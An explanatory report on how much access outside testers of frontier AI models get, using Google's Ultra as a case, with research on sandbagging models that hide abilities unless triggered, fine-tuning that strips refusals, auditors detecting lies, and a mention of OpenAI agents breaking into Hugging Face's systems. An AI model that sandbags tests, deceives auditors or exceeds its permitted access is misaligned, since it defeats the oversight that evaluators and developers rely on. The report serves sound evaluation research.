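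A company can partly make up for a short test by giving testers deeper access. In the earlier example, a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" 1% of the time. A tester who can only read replies needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, while one who can see the word probabilities can read the 1% from a single query. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find through queries, even for a tester who has read all the documents.

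The levels are a proposal, not an industry standard. Charnock and colleagues based them on public information, the research literature and discussions with experts, and expect to revise them.

### Where the testing of Ultra falls

Ultra's outside testers had black-box access and one item from the grey-box list: control over some of the settings for how the model picks words. They didn't have a version of the model without safety training, which is an important item on the black-box list. Some testers could turn off some filters, but the model itself could still refuse requests.

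The groups testing Ultra received information at the minimal end of the scale, and possibly below it. They had help from Google's experts but couldn't search the training data. Google doesn't say whether they saw its instructions to the model, its own test results or a description of the safeguards, though it may have told them more than it published.

The strongest aspect of outside groups' access to Ultra was how long they may have had it. A group that started on 2 January had 27 working days before the public release on 8 February, while one that started in mid-January had fewer than 20. Google gives no starting dates, so some groups may have had access that met the 20-day standard while others did not.

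The published terms fall short of AL1, mainly because the testers had no version of the model without refusal training. Charnock and colleagues wrote their scheme two years later, so it would be unfair to call this a breach. But the scheme shows that Google could have given the testers much more access without handing over the weights.

### How much further training reveals

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured what testers gain from being able to train a model. It studied models that sandbag, meaning they hide their abilities during tests. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

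One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging, meaning they performed worse than they could unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, although two had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing how the first team had made them.

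In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could question the models and look at their internal activity, but not train them. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught Oak, but they also suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar, which was not honest, was the only one fit for release.

In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar further on a single correct example raised its scores so much that they recognised it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one of the honest models but no longer flagged Oak, so they ended with two correct out of five.

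That is a poor result, but the testers ran out of time before trying further training on the one kind of task where Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have been enough to identify Oak as sandbagging. So the testers needed time as well as access, which supports Charnock and colleagues' decision to score the two separately.

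Further training can also teach a model something new. Oak gained 35 points but had been hiding only 13, and one honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Such gains can cause false alarms when testing whether a model is hiding ability, but they are useful for finding out what a thief could do with stolen weights, because a thief could train the model too.

The researchers built the sandbagging in this experiment into the models, and it may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops by itself. The experiment also had only one team of testers and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often testers would succeed.

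Before releasing the weights of a model called gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model further for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become. Anyone could do the same once the weights were public. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for biology and hacking.

On one set of written biology questions, the model prepared for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. The overall improvement in biology came partly from the model no longer refusing and partly from greater ability. On professional-level hacking challenges, the gain was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused those tasks, so training could not raise its score by removing refusals.

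OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model stayed below the company's "High" danger threshold in both subjects, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Testing with deeper access can therefore make a reassuring conclusion more believable, and doesn't always produce a more alarming one.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from 65 versions of a small open model in which researchers had tried to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology. In 64 of them, further training recovered at least as much of that knowledge as the best prompting method did.

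These results suggest that the lack of training access weakened the weapons tests of Ultra more than the hacking tests. Ultra's safety training covered dangerous substances, so refusals could easily have masked any knowledge it had. Its trouble with long hacking challenges looks more like a real weakness. But Wallace and colleagues say more training helped gpt-oss so little partly because it had already been trained extensively to work through long tasks. Ultra was an earlier kind of model and might have gained more.

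Google DeepMind has since accepted the principle. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers should try to bring out the abilities that a motivated bad actor could with comparable effort, including by training the model further. It leaves open how much effort is enough, because testers can always find some way to improve a score.

### When a look inside helps

Further training changes a model, while other forms of access only let the tester see more of it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much seeing more of a model helps an audit, compared with having more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information each one received.

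Whether more data or access to the model's internals helped more depended on the task. When auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently, more data reduced their error by 0.04 to 0.10 if they had enough computing power, while access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in the outputs.

Access mattered much more when the auditor had to detect a dishonest company. In this test, the company sometimes passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. An auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, however much data it had. It did better as it saw more of the calculation behind each answer, because a false answer is easier to invent than a whole matching calculation.

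For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four large language models to test how well the auditor could tell lies from honest replies. The score is how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 example conversations and no view of the internals, the auditor scored 0.90 on average. Adding a view of one internal layer raised the score to 0.98. With that view and only 100 examples, it scored 0.92. Seeing more layers added almost nothing.

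With all the data and full access, the auditor's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies it hadn't seen in training. A tester who can see inside a model may therefore still not recognise a new kind of deception.

None of these tasks tests for dangerous capabilities, and two of them used very small models, so the numbers can't be applied to Gemini. They do suggest that the benefit of more access varies from case to case.

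### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. Someone reading a test result can use it to work out how much the level of access should matter.

Suppose that before any test, there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability. Suppose also that the test never gives a false alarm, and that if the model has the capability, the test finds it with probability c. The chance that the model has the capability despite a clean result is then

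0.1 × (1 − c) / (0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9)

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 such models have the dangerous capability. A test that detects it half the time catches 50 of them. The other 50 pass, along with the 900 models that lack it, so 50 of the 950 models that pass have the capability, or 5.3%. A test that detects it 90% of the time misses only 10, so 10 of the 910 models that pass have it, or 1.1%.

| Chance that the test finds the capability | Chance that a model with a clean result has it |
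| --- | --- |
| No test | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The two tests can lead to the same public statement, such as "outside testers found no dangerous capability", but the remaining risk is nearly five times as high after the weaker test. Readers can't tell which figure applies unless they know whether the testers could remove the refusals, train the model or spend more than a week on it.

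The reader could assume that each test is equally likely to be the one the company used. The average chance of finding the capability would then be 70%, and the remaining risk would be 3.2%. This risk estimate depends partly on the reader's guess about access, so the company could make it much more accurate by publishing the terms of access.

Clean results from several groups are not necessarily stronger evidence of safety than a clean result from one. If two groups each have an independent 50% chance of finding a capability the model has, the second clean result lowers the risk that the model has it from 5.3% to 2.7%. If the same refusal stops both groups, the risk stays at 5.3%. Google gave Ultra to several groups, but they all tested a model with safety training, so they may have missed some of the same capabilities.

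Knowing the level of access doesn't give an exact value for c, because testers also differ in skill. One way to estimate c is to give testers models with known hidden abilities and count how many they find, as Taylor and colleagues did on a small scale. Their testers caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. They also raised false alarms about all three honest models in the first phase and two in the second, so real tests may produce more false alarms than this calculation assumes. If half of the harmless models also failed the better test, the risk after a clean result would double from 1.1% to 2.2%, because fewer harmless models would pass.

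### What companies risk by giving more access

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. The most obvious is that someone could steal the weights. Even limited internal information, such as word probabilities, can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

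Deeper tests also take staff time. The company has to set up secure systems, vet the evaluators and answer their questions, often just before a release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that volunteering for close inspection could leave a company more exposed to lawsuits than a rival that refuses. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written about a breach.

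These objections are strongest against sharing the weights and the full training data. They are much weaker against giving testers a version without refusals that stays on the company's own servers. A malicious tester could misuse that version, but it reveals little more about the model's design than the ordinary one. Charnock and colleagues judge in their January paper that companies could clearly provide AL2.

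That judgement comes from people who favour more access. Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper, also co-wrote the study by Che and colleagues and both papers by Charnock and colleagues, so these sources aren't independent of one another.

### Where black-box tests are enough

Cen and Alur (2024) make the best case for black-box tests in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, because only the trained model shows how a system actually behaves, which documents and training data can only suggest. They compare a black-box test to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every part.

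Black-box tests have practical advantages too. Auditors can use the same test on models with different designs and easily repeat it after every update. The company doesn't have to reveal its methods. The finished product is the right thing to test for a claim such as "this chatbot rarely gives ordinary users dangerous instructions", because testing a version without filters would give the wrong answer.

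Cen and Alur also argue that the results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice, but that holds only if the company connects the auditor to the system it will release. The dishonest company in the study by Goyal and colleagues broke this condition, and the auditor couldn't tell from the final answers alone. Sarah Cen co-wrote both papers, so the later one is a useful check on the earlier one. There is no sign that Google misled auditors in this way with Ultra.

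Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient. They suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. A weak test will nearly always leave a presumption of safety standing, but it proves very little if the company has to show that its model is safe. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on who bears the burden of proof.

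### Letting testers in without letting the weights out

Companies can give auditors more than a chat window without releasing the model. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors can run almost any analysis on a model but can't copy its weights. Such an interface needs careful design, because outputs that look harmless can sometimes reveal the weights when combined. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and then send them to the company to run on the real one.

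Another option is to bring the testers to the company. Nuclear inspectors already work this way, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them. The company can require visiting evaluators to use company computers, log what they do and check what they take away. It can also ask them not to join a competitor for some time afterwards. Its own employees may be free to join a competitor immediately, so visiting evaluators may pose less risk than employees do.

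AI companies began to try this in 2026. In March, one staff member at the evaluator METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues write that outsiders could hardly have noticed one of these weaknesses without knowing Anthropic's systems.

A second visit was more restricted. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices that summer. Even on site, they couldn't query the main model involved. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

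The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more such visits. But most outside tests in 2026 still went through an API. The visits so far examined how companies control their own AI agents, so they don't replace tests of what a model could do for a criminal.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, contains the most detailed official expectations on access. It says companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods for access, but doesn't list what each includes.

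Charnock and colleagues designed their levels to fill this gap, matching AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They conclude that evaluators should get at least AL1, including the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. The Code asks for that version when outsiders monitor a model after its release, and they infer that the same should apply before release because the risks and costs are similar.

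The 20-day standard would have been a big change for some companies, such as Anthropic, which gave outside evaluators a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Ultra's testers may have had longer, but under this reading of the Code, the model they received wouldn't have been enough.

The Code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce those rules from August 2026. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues listed the Code among the regulatory requirements for outside evaluation, along with an Illinois law that requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit checks whether a company has complied with that law, so a company could pass it without giving anyone AL2 access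 to its models.
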